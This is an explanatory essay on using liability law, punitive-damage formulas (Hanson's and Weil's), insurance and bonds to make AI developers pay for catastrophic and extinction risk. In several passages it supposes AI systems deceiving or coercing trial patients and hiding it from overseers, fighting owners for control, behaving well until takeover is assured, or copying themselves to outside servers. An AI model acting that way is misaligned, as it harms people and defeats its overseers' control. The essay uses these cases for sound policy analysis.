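Limited assets also lead people into activities they should avoid altogether. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose at most $100 million. Such injurers may not buy insurance either. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 accident, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would not otherwise have to pay. Shavell shows that people below a certain level of wealth buy no cover.

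The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes the owner pay only if he was careless. Fitting the valve then frees him from liability even if the boiler bursts, so he buys it if he has at least $2 million, rather than $2.2 million. But a court has to know what proper care would have been. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, thinks victims of an AI system would struggle to name a precaution that would have saved them, because nobody knows how to build reliably safe systems. Courts also tend to ask only how carefully an activity was done. After a road accident they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. But for the one-in-a-million project, the main question is whether to go ahead at all.

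With the survivable project, the firm expects to pay only $100 million in damages, a tenth of the expected harm. A $300 million safeguard that halved the danger would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but save the firm only $50 million in damages, so the firm wouldn't buy it.

The firm's expected loss from the extinction project is at most $1 million, while the expected harm is $80 billion. The firm's shareholders would bear that $1 million expected loss with or without liability law.

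### Strict liability and shared liability

One response is to make lawsuits easier for victims to win. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from July 2026 that any American state could adopt, would make the largest AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could recover full damages from any large developer that helped build the AI model, and that developer could then claim a share from the others. A large developer that released a model for download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

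This would help after a survivable catastrophe. If families suing for negligence won only half the time, the firm in the example would expect to pay $50 million instead of $100 million. Strict liability would restore the full amount, but it would not raise the $1 trillion limit. The bill does nothing about extinction, because it requires a catastrophe to have happened and somebody to sue, and it includes no damages for harm that nearly happened. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) proposes deciding when to make companies liable without fault based on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Developers can reduce the risk of extinction, but nobody can insure it.

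Another response is to make more money available for damages. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible firm can pay, the other leading AI firms should cover the rest. American states do something similar when an insurer fails. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, which might be measured by computing power, model size or AI revenue.

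Suppose there are five such firms, each worth $1 trillion. The survivable project would now cost the industry an expected $500 million, half the expected harm. A $200 million safeguard that halved the danger would still save the firm running the project only $50 million, but it would save the five firms $250 million in total, so they would gain by splitting the cost. Friedman hopes this shared gain would lead firms to watch each other, share safety tools and agree to outside audits.

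A firm might be more careless if its rivals paid for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible firm pay everything it has before the others pay anything, which leaves its incentive to be careful no weaker than it is now. The method for dividing the bill among firms seems a bigger weakness. It uses computing power, model size and revenue, so a firm that spent heavily on safety would owe as much as a reckless one of the same size.

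Shared liability doesn't adequately price the risk of extinction either. Five firms could together lose $5 trillion, which makes the expected loss $5 million for the project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but nobody would be left to collect the damages. Shared liability might still help indirectly, if the tools that firms shared to prevent smaller catastrophes also made extinction less likely.

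Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study a rule that charges producers before a disaster happens, by making them pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents. They model products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents but may also carry a small risk of a disaster too large for full liability to be practical. The higher damages can discourage a producer from handing too much control to the AI, which can leave society better off even if the rule reduces research.

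Suppose ordinary accidents do an expected $10 million of harm a year, and the extreme risk adds an expected $40 million that no court could collect. If the producer pays five times the damage in every ordinary accident, its expected bill is $50 million, equal to the total expected harm. Research that halves both risks saves the producer $25 million, the same amount it saves society. But research that halves only the extreme risk saves society $20 million and the producer nothing.

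Chen and Hua reach the same conclusion in general. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of research when the research reduces both kinds of risk, but not when it is aimed only at the extreme risk. In the abstract of the later version, in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better in the second case. Of the three ideas, this kind of liability is the only one that could make a firm pay for a risk of extinction, because the payments come from accidents that courts survive.

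### Hanson's formula

Some ordinary accidents are more relevant to extinction risk than others. An AI that lies to its owners is more worrying than a self-driving car that misjudges a bend, so it makes sense to concentrate the extra damages on cases like the lying AI. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in the blog post *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone.

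Hanson is less worried than many people about this scenario, and wanted a policy that would help if the danger is large and cost little if it is small. He points out that the scenario needs many things to go wrong together: the AI has to find a huge improvement to itself, its values have to change, its owners have to miss or ignore the signs, and it has to hide its plans or fight off control. For every case in which all of this happens, he expects many more in which only some of it does, such as an AI trying to deceive its owners and getting caught. Firms that expected to pay heavily for such failures would work to prevent them, which would also make the full disaster less likely.

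He would set the damages at

D = (M + H) × Fⁿ

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, F is a multiplier above one, and n is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. There are eight possible signs: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property.

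Suppose H and M are both $10 million. If F is 2, an incident with four signs costs the firm $320 million, and one with all eight costs $5.1 billion. If F is 10, the same incidents cost $200 billion and $2 quadrillion. Hanson leaves the values of M and F open to debate, so we can learn very little from the formula alone about how much a firm would pay.

Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives each sign the same weight, and many are matters of degree, such as how far an AI is "self-improving". Weil says Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil expects they would need plenty of it anyway.

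### Weil's formula

Weil's alternative extends an older idea about punitive damages, which are damages on top of the victim's actual loss. If only one victim in four sues, a careless firm pays for a quarter of the harm it does. Courts can correct this by making the firm pay four times the loss in each successful case, and Polinsky and Shavell argued that they should set punitive damages this way. No one could sue a firm after human extinction, so Weil would make firms pay for the risk of extinction when they are sued over smaller harms.

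His main example is an AI running a trial of a risky new drug. The AI can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The patients fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and was lucky that its faults showed up in a drug trial instead of in something worse.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a numerical example of the case, in which a hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, more than anyone could pay. The expected harm was therefore $2 billion, which is divided among the patients, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

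The general formula appears in Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

where

- N is the total expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation, because the firm couldn't pay it or no court would survive
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages
- CT is the total expected harm for which victims could collect compensation
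- EP is the elasticity of the uncollectable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury
- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

The elasticity measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

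For the one-in-a-million project, N is $80 billion. Suppose that an AI model from the project injures two groups of patients, who suffer equal losses. It deceived the first group, and preventing such deception would reduce the risk of extinction in proportion, so EP is 1. The second group suffered from a simple dosing error with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the first group receives

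$80 billion × 1/2 × 1/0.6 = $66.7 billion

and the second receives $13.3 billion. Together they receive the full $80 billion. If the developer had taken precautions that halved the risk of extinction, N would have been $40 billion, and it would have paid half as much even if the same patients had fallen ill.

N includes every harm too large to collect damages for, so it covers some survivable catastrophes. In an example Weil gave Filan, the same system carries two risks: a million deaths, with a probability of one in 10,000, and human extinction, with a probability of one in a million. At $10 million a life, N would then be $81 billion.

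Such awards would make the patients extremely rich, but the firm's incentive depends only on what it pays. The abstract of Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* mentions sending part of the money to an AI safety fund. Hanson, too, would give some of the money to a much wider group than the victims.

### How likely the near miss has to be

Weil wants developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. Whether his formula achieves this depends on whether CT is expected or actual harm. He defines it as the total *expected* compensable harm, but then writes that estimating it depends on how much harm the system has "actually done". His drug trial example also uses actual harm, since it divides the $2 billion among the patients who were hurt.

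The two readings lead to very different results when the near miss is not certain to happen. Suppose the one-in-a-million project has a 10% chance of a near miss that does $10 million of harm, with no other compensable harm and an elasticity ratio of 1. If CT is the actual harm, the victims receive $80 billion in punitive damages. The firm has a 10% chance of paying this, so it expects to pay $8 billion. It goes ahead because that is less than the $10 billion it gains.

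If CT is the expected harm, it is $1 million, because the near miss had a 10% chance of happening. The victims' shares, CP/CT, then add up to 10, and the damages are $800 billion. The firm expects to pay a tenth of that, which is the correct $80 billion. CT must mean expected harm if Weil's scheme is to work as he intends.

However, dividing by the probability of a near miss quickly produces damages that the firm can't pay. If that probability is 1%, the award has to be $8 trillion. The table excludes ordinary compensation and uses an assumed limit of $1 trillion on what the firm can pay.

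| Chance of a near miss | Damages needed | What the firm expects to pay | What it expects to pay if CT is actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $160 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $10 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $1 billion | $0.08 billion |

The firm can pay the correct amount only if the chance of a near miss is at least 8%. Between 1% and 8%, it expects to pay less than the harm but more than it gains, so it would still abandon the project. But it would have little reason to make the project safer. At a 2% chance, the damages would be $4 trillion. Halving the risk of extinction would reduce them to $2 trillion, which would still bankrupt the firm.

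The scheme also stops working properly when the risk of extinction is large, so it best suits a rich firm taking a small risk. Even if a near miss were certain, a $1 trillion firm could cover the damages only if the risk of extinction were at most one in 80,000. At 5%, the median estimate AI researchers gave, the damages, N, would be $4 quadrillion. Weil acknowledges that for some systems the chance of catastrophe could be so high that the damages would be uncollectable.

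### Would there be a warning?

The scheme works only if small failures have the same causes as extinction and are reasonably likely to come first. This has happened with nuclear reactors, where the accident at Three Mile Island followed the same sequence of failures as the earlier near miss at Davis-Besse. But nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, so no injured plaintiff could have received punitive damages. Likewise, a developer whose AI tried to escape and failed without hurting anyone would pay no damages.

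AI may also give fewer warnings than a reactor. When a faulty valve fails doesn't depend on how much damage the failure would do, but an AI that wanted to take control might behave well until it was confident of success. Filan describes a version of this worry in which a highly capable AI either causes no trouble or does terrible things and gets away with them.

Weil offers several reasons to expect near misses even so. Some systems may aim only to finish a particular task, so the prospect of being caught afterwards wouldn't deter them. Others may have ambitious goals but lack the ability to achieve them. A system that could succeed later may still act early, because its developers might change its goals if it waits. Developers also can't be sure in advance which kind of system they have built, so the possibility of a near miss still affects their decisions.

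Weil also points out that the scheme can work without anyone ever paying damages. If the law is clear beforehand, a developer that expects to pay for a near miss will try to prevent it, so a lack of lawsuits wouldn't prove that the scheme had failed. But the developer must still believe that its system could plausibly have a near miss, and Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the scheme would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

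Hanson's argument is good evidence that a disaster could go partly wrong in many ways, but not that these partial failures are likely. If an AI were clever enough to wait, most of those on his list might be less likely than a complete failure.

### Preventing the lawsuit instead of the disaster

A developer that fears near-miss damages can avoid them by making its system safer, or by eliminating the near misses without making it safer. Weil describes a developer whose tests suggest that a new model has dangerous aims. The developer could cheaply train away the specific bad behaviour it noticed, but this would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. It could also retrain the model at greater cost, or wait until researchers have better tools. Weil hopes the threat of damages would help the people inside the company who argue for waiting.

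The table suggests it could do the opposite. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the firm expects to pay $80 billion, and halving the risk of extinction would save it $40 billion. A cheap fix that cut the chance of a near miss to 1% without making anyone safer would save it $70 billion, because the firm would go bankrupt before paying the full damages.

Weil told Filan that he worries about this failure. The formula partly protects against it. If the chance of a near miss falls from 50% to 10%, the damages rise fivefold and the firm still expects to pay $80 billion, so it gains nothing until the award exceeds its assets. If CT meant actual harm, every near miss prevented would save the firm money. The elasticities also help, by putting most of the damages on injuries that are hard to prevent without also reducing the risk of extinction. But they only divide N among injuries. If a system's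 only likely injuries were trivial ones with an elasticity of 0.01, EP/EA would be 1 and the whole charge would fall on those injuries, so preventing them would remove it.

Liability could also lead developers to avoid investigating risks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that it discourages AI companies from finding and disclosing new risks, although society relies heavily on them to do so. Weil's N depends partly on what the developer knew, so an internal memo estimating a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster could cost the developer a lot of money. Weil tries to remove this incentive to stay ignorant by including what the developer reasonably should have known. That works for tests every careful company runs, but an outsider may not know that a new kind of test was possible. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks liability can't replace regulation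 in advance, with government or neutral experts checking that companies investigate properly.

### What juries would have to estimate

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to Weil's scheme. The injuries that accompany uninsurable risks may be hard to find, courts will guess how closely those injuries are related to the risks, the damages will give developers only a vague signal about what to fix, and the scheme may be unconstitutional. Trout would instead charge developers a fee in advance.

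The guessing is a serious problem, because a jury that put the risk of extinction at one in 10 million would set N at $8 billion, while one that put it at one in 100,000 would set N at $800 billion. Weil suggests building an estimate from tests of the model. For each route to disaster, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model could follow it and the chance that the model would do so if it could. The total would be a lower bound, because evaluators may not have tested every route.

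The jury must also avoid hindsight. N is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system. A near miss shows that the system was probably flawed, but it also makes the system less likely to kill everyone, since the developer will now withdraw it. Weil would let the jury use the failure only as evidence of what the developer should have known.

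He has two replies to the charge that juries can't do this. The first is that any policy to reduce AI risk relies at least implicitly on an estimate of the risk, and a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a system failed, so it knows more than a regulator would have beforehand. The second is that juries don't need to be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average.

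His point about averages fails when awards approach the firm's assets. Suppose a firm has $1 trillion and the correct award is $800 billion, but juries are equally likely to award nothing or $1.6 trillion. The average award is correct, but the firm can pay at most $1 trillion, so it pays $500 billion on average after a near miss. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the firm expects to pay $50 billion for $80 billion of expected harm.

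Trout also suspects that developers would find it less risky to spend money on lawyers than on safety. McMichael (2013) reports evidence that punitive damages haven't given companies strong incentives to take extra precautions, which supports Trout's suspicion. But this evidence comes from large, unpredictable awards, and a formula written into law might create stronger incentives if juries could apply it consistently.

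Existing law on deaths could even make N zero. In almost every American state, a dead person's estate can sue for losses suffered before death, and certain relatives can sue for what they lost. Neither can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. If extinction were quick and painless, there would be no medical bills and no surviving relatives, so legal damages would be zero. Weil doubts that a court would actually reach that result, but he wants states to change the law so that damages include the value of life.

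### Would the Constitution allow it?

Punitive damages in the United States normally require malice or recklessness, which few AI cases would meet. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and suggested that an amount close to the compensation would have been about right. The Court set no fixed limit, but it said, as quoted in a Federalist Society article, that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process.

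In Weil's drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. For the one-in-a-million project, with a 10% chance of a near miss that does $10 million of harm, they are 80,000 times the compensation. To keep the ratio at nine to one, the near miss would have to do about $89 billion of harm, which is too much to count as a small failure.

Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios, and that large punitive damages are justified whenever ordinary compensation would deter too little. He also thinks a statute would help. One reason the U.S. Supreme Court gave for the limit is that people should have fair notice of what conduct the law punishes and how severely. A statute that published the formula in advance would give developers that notice. But the Constitution also forbids "grossly excessive" punishments, and judges might find 80,000 to one excessive however much warning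 the developer had. Legislators could avoid part of this objection by calling the payment a charge for the risk instead of a punishment, but the payment would then look much more like a tax.

Weil doesn't expect courts to make the change themselves, since they haven't adopted the simpler rule from Polinsky and Shavell, who he notes are far more prestigious than he is. Legislatures have mostly changed liability law to protect defendants. He is more hopeful if governments come to consider banning or pausing AI development, because making companies pay for their risks would then seem moderate.

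Even a good statute would have little effect on some AI developers. An American court can award damages against a foreign developer but may be unable to collect them if its assets are abroad, so Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Governments can usually refuse to be sued, and officials care more about politics than about damages that taxpayers would pay. If the United States and China took over their leading AI companies, the threat of a lawsuit would do little to slow either country.

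## Insurance

The boiler owner with only $1 million had no reason to buy the $20,000 valve. Suppose the law requires him to carry $10 million of liability insurance. An insurer that inspects the boiler will take about $90,000 a year off the premium if he fits the valve, so he buys it. He still has only $1 million to lose, but through the premium he pays for all of the expected harm each year, before any accident.

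*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a review by Trout, cites studies of environmental damage in which firms with few assets took too little care and compulsory insurance helped. Requiring AI developers to buy insurance therefore seems natural, if someone can sell it to them.

### How an insurer can afford the fires

If each fire costs $300,000, the insurer with 300,000 houses and 1,000 fires a year expects to pay $300 million annually, or $1,000 a house. It also keeps a reserve for worse years. Because the fires are independent, $30 million, or only $100 a house, will cover the extra losses in almost any bad year.

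If all 300,000 houses were instead in one dry forest, where they burned down together once every 300 years on average, the expected claims would still be $300 million a year. But a fire would bring $90 billion in claims at once, and it could come next summer. If the insurer raised that money in advance from investors who wanted an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, this would add $4.5 billion a year, or $15,000 a house, and most owners would rather go without cover. In practice, the insurer would pass much of the risk to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), who would pool it with the risks of Japanese earthquakes and Florida hurricanes. This lowers the cost as long as the disasters don't all happen together.

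Insurers can also reduce the number of fires. They make customers pay the first part of each loss, charge less for safer houses and refuse to cover the riskiest ones. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) points out that a fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner gains nothing from that, but an insurer that covers the whole street pays fewer claims, so it may pay for fire prevention that no single owner would buy.

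### The conditions for insuring a risk

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces Baruch Berliner's standard 1982 test of insurability to six conditions. The table applies them to house fires and to extinction caused by AI.

| Condition | House fires | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is accidental | Yes, apart from arson | Yes, unless somebody intends it |
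| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Yes, from past claims | No, there is no record |
| Losses are independent | Mostly | No, everyone dies in the same event |
| The largest loss has a manageable limit | Yes, the value of the house | No, $80 quadrillion for the living alone |
| Buyer and seller can agree on a premium | Yes | No buyer has a reason to pay |
| Cover doesn't make the customer careless | Yes, if the insurer can inspect | Yes, because the cover is worthless |

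Insurance also works only if the claimant and the insurer survive the loss, and neither would survive extinction. When a disaster is too big for private insurers, governments usually step in, but Trout notes that a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

The project that might kill a million people does better on this test. Claimants and insurers would survive, and the $10 trillion loss is finite. But all the deaths would come from one event, and insurers have no record of such events that they could use to calculate a premium.

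### A policy that costs nothing to sell

If the law required developers to buy cover against extinction, insurers would readily sell it, because no one would be left to make a claim.

Suppose every developer must hold a policy that pays $80 quadrillion if its AI kills everyone. The insurer collects the premium today and never pays out, because it owes nothing if humanity survives and nobody is left to claim or to pay if humanity dies out. The insurer's owners would die in the catastrophe whether or not they had sold the policy, so selling it costs them only the paperwork. If one insurer asked for $1 million, another could ask for $900,000 and keep almost all of it, and competition would push the premium down until it barely covered the paperwork.

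The premium would be the same whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in two. A developer that halved the risk would save nothing on its premium, and the insurer would have no reason to send inspectors. Every developer would have a certificate of insurance, but the law would not make any of them more careful.

A regulator could try to prevent this by making the insurer hold reserves. Nobody can hold $80 quadrillion, so requiring the full amount would effectively ban the project. If the regulator settled for $2 billion, the insurer could keep it in government bonds and would lose it only in a disaster that destroyed the bonds anyway, so the premium would stay close to zero. The regulator could instead fix the premium at the $80 billion of expected harm. That would stop the project, but the premium would in effect be a tax that the insurer collects and keeps.

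The same problem affects a policy that covers every kind of AI catastrophe. If a firm ran both example projects, the insurer would expect $1 billion of claims from the one that might kill a million people and none from the one that might kill everybody, even though the second does 80 times as much expected harm. Any safety advice from the insurer would therefore be about the first project.

### Insuring a million deaths

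For the survivable project, full insurance would give the firm a reason to buy the $300 million safeguard, which liability couldn't. With $10 trillion of cover and a premium equal to the expected claims, halving the danger would save the firm $500 million, compared with $50 million under liability alone.

But nobody could supply $10 trillion of cover, which is about 300 times the $32.5 billion that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers. That was the largest insured loss in history at the time. The table, which leaves out the insurer's own costs, shows that smaller policies achieve little.

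| Limit of the policy | Expected claims | Saved by halving the danger |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| $2 billion | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $200 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |

The safeguard pays for itself through lower premiums only if the policy's limit is at least $6 trillion. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a limit well above what the developer could pay alone, but suggests that a limit far above $200 billion would reduce AI activity without producing more care. In this example, however, more care requires a higher limit. A $200 billion limit is also well below what a $1 trillion firm could pay, so the policy would give victims nothing they couldn't already have won from the firm.

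Real premiums would also be much higher than the table suggests. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit to cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million, hundreds of times the expected claims in the table. Insurers facing a new risk charge for their own uncertainty as well as for the danger, and a safeguard reduces the premium only if they believe it works.

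### How America insures its reactors

Proposals for AI insurance usually start from nuclear power. American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't provide it, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act requires operators to insure the public against accidents and limits their liability. Congress has extended it to 2065.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that, as of July 2025, each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance from a pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year. The $500 million has to last for the site's whole lifetime, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*.

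If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer comes to $15 billion. With the first layer and a possible 5% surcharge, the total is a little over $16 billion. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. Federal rules in the eCFR limit the charge to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If the damage exceeded the total, Congress would decide whether to provide more.

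Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the Three Mile Island accident, well within the first layer of coverage. The full $16 billion of coverage would pay for about one six-hundredth of the loss from a million deaths.

Much of this money does little to reward a careful operator. Every large reactor owes an equal share of the second layer, whoever caused the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Suppose one reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole layer. Halving that chance saves the industry $750,000 a year on average, but the reactor's owner gets only about $8,000 of it. The government also used to charge operators for indemnity in proportion to a plant's maximum power. As Trout points out, an operator could lower that fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

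The private premiums are better designed. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adds a surcharge for plants that do badly. Its ratings of the plants broadly agree with Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports and the industry's own safety index.

The equal shares also gave operators a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island they had another reason, since a second accident anywhere might have turned the public against all of them. They inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the mutual insurer that covers damage to their own plants requires them to join. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, according to Trout, the institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

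Insurers also estimated the danger well. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the accident record in 1992, the insurers' figure proved much closer. This is the best evidence that insurers can price a disaster they have rarely seen, although they were estimating damage to reactor cores, which had happened several times by then. They have also kept their own exposure small, since after inflation the first layer is not much larger than it was in 1957.

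### Insurers back away from AI

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk altogether. Most business policies were written before generative AI became common and don't mention it, so insurers may have to pay for losses they never included in the premium. The Washington think tank CSIS describes how insurers are now changing the wording in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. State regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover just for being accused of using it.

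Some of these insurers may never use their exclusions. AIG got permission for one but says it has no current plans to use it. Other insurers are selling new policies for particular AI failures. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers offer cover for false statements by chatbots, models that become less accurate over time, and deepfake fraud. Their comparison relied mainly on public descriptions, which may overstate what the contracts cover. The limits are also low, at $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

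CSIS cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, in which generative AI failed three of Berliner's insurability criteria outright. CSIS's two lists of these failures don't match, but both include the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's inability to see how customers use AI. The largest possible loss is a problem because many businesses use the same few models. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A fault in one model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

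CSIS calls insurers' refusal to cover AI risks "regulating by withdrawal" and worries that it will slow the adoption of AI. It would probably have less effect on safety at the companies that build AI. A rich developer may be more careful without insurance because it has to pay for its own mistakes, while a poor one goes bankrupt and leaves its victims to bear the losses.

### When insurers make people safer

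Insurers make people safer only if their efforts to reduce risk outweigh the carelessness that insurance can encourage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that they sometimes do, mostly where customers were already taking too little care and where the insurer can't easily escape a large loss. Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that sells AI insurance services, although the company didn't fund the research.

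Some of the evidence that insurance reduces risk is good. American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. Insurance also seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but some studies find that it worsens small, frequent pollution. Insurers' role in the historical successes is harder to judge. Injury rates at work halved between 1926 and 1945, after American employers became liable for injuries and insurers sent engineers into the factories, but machines and working practices would have changed in those years anyway. Insurers' effect on reactor safety is also hard to isolate, because a strict federal regulator oversaw reactors too.

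Sceptics' best evidence comes from cyber insurance. After a hack, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could be evidence of negligence. This lowers the insurer's bill but makes the next hack more likely. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect similar problems with AI insurance and doubt that premiums will reward safety. Trout replies that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections such as a second login step. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would make it expensive to deploy AI very widely, though it wouldn't make each system safer.

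Trout proposes strict liability because a firm that has to pay whether or not it was careless gains nothing by having its lawyers hide evidence of carelessness. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many victims already have health insurance. When the injurer's insurer covers the same injuries, the public pays for two sets of insurance, the second through higher prices. If strict liability adds more to that cost than it saves in injuries, it hurts the people it is supposed to protect. This objection is fair for everyday accidents but weaker for a disaster that kills a million people. Most of the loss would then be the value of the lives, which health insurance doesn't cover, and even a small gain in safety would be worth a great deal.

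Insurers have done worst with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before September 2001, American business policies typically covered terrorism at no extra cost. Afterwards insurers excluded it or raised the price steeply, and at Chicago's O'Hare Airport the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. In 2020 life insurers coped fairly well with COVID because they had planned for epidemics. Business-interruption insurers hadn't planned for long lockdowns and took heavy losses.

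The record suggests that insurers work hard on safety when they face a large loss and have to keep covering it. When they are free to exclude a risk or limit their payments, they usually do that instead because it is cheaper, and they are currently free to exclude AI.

### A mutual for AI developers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes a law requiring the few most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already use captives, but a captive can hardly refuse its owner, and it has no reason to fund research that would help rivals.

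Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million of cover. Trout therefore wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies cover them jointly, at a higher price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report whose contributors include people at insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also suggests a mutual for the worst risks, perhaps alongside catastrophe bonds and government support.

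A mutual of this kind would be poor at pooling risk. Suppose it has five members, each with a 1% chance a year of a $2 billion claim. Each would pay $20 million a year, and a single claim would use up 20 years of all five members' premiums. If all five had copied the same faulty safety method, the claims could total $10 billion at once. Trout concedes that pooling isn't very effective here, and bases the case for a mutual on preventing claims. It could employ specialists to model disasters, inspect its members and pay for safety research that no single company would fund. Mutuals have the best record of any type of insurer at reducing losses, because customers keep the savings. Insurers are also exempt from much of American antitrust law, which would make it easier for rival developers to cooperate.

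The weakness is that the members would own their inspector. Trout notes that no single company would control the board, but the companies would control it together, and all of them would benefit from low premiums and easy inspections as long as outsiders bore any damage above $2 billion. Reactor operators had a federal regulator that could shut them down if they went easy on each other. Without a similar regulator, AI developers in a race would be tempted to set the standard at whatever they were already doing.

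Since the mutual would never pay a claim for extinction, its premiums wouldn't reflect that risk. Its inspectors might still reduce it. In one of the accidents on Trout's list, an AI model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The mutual would want to prevent that to avoid paying the claims, and the same precautions could stop a more capable model from escaping permanently. But it would have no financial reason to pay for a precaution that worked only against extinction.

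## Surety bonds, escrow and catastrophe bonds

A bond secures a particular duty with money, or a guarantor's promise of money, before the work starts, whereas an insurer charges for a risk and pays if things go wrong. A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to provide such bonds. A company that strips a hillside for coal must restore the land afterwards, and the bond lets the state pay for the restoration if the company doesn't do it.

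### A promise with three parties

The usual guarantee is a surety bond. The surety, often an insurance company, promises to pay the state if the mining company fails to restore the land. The mining company, which owes that duty, is called the principal, and the state, which can claim the money, is called the obligee.

Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, explains how surety bonds differ from insurance. A surety expects its customer to bear the loss, so it normally pays only if the customer has gone bankrupt or disappeared, while an insurer pays for solvent customers too. The surety therefore cares mainly about the risk of bankruptcy and tends to charge a simple percentage of the bond's face value. An insurer's price depends much more on how dangerous the customer's activities are.

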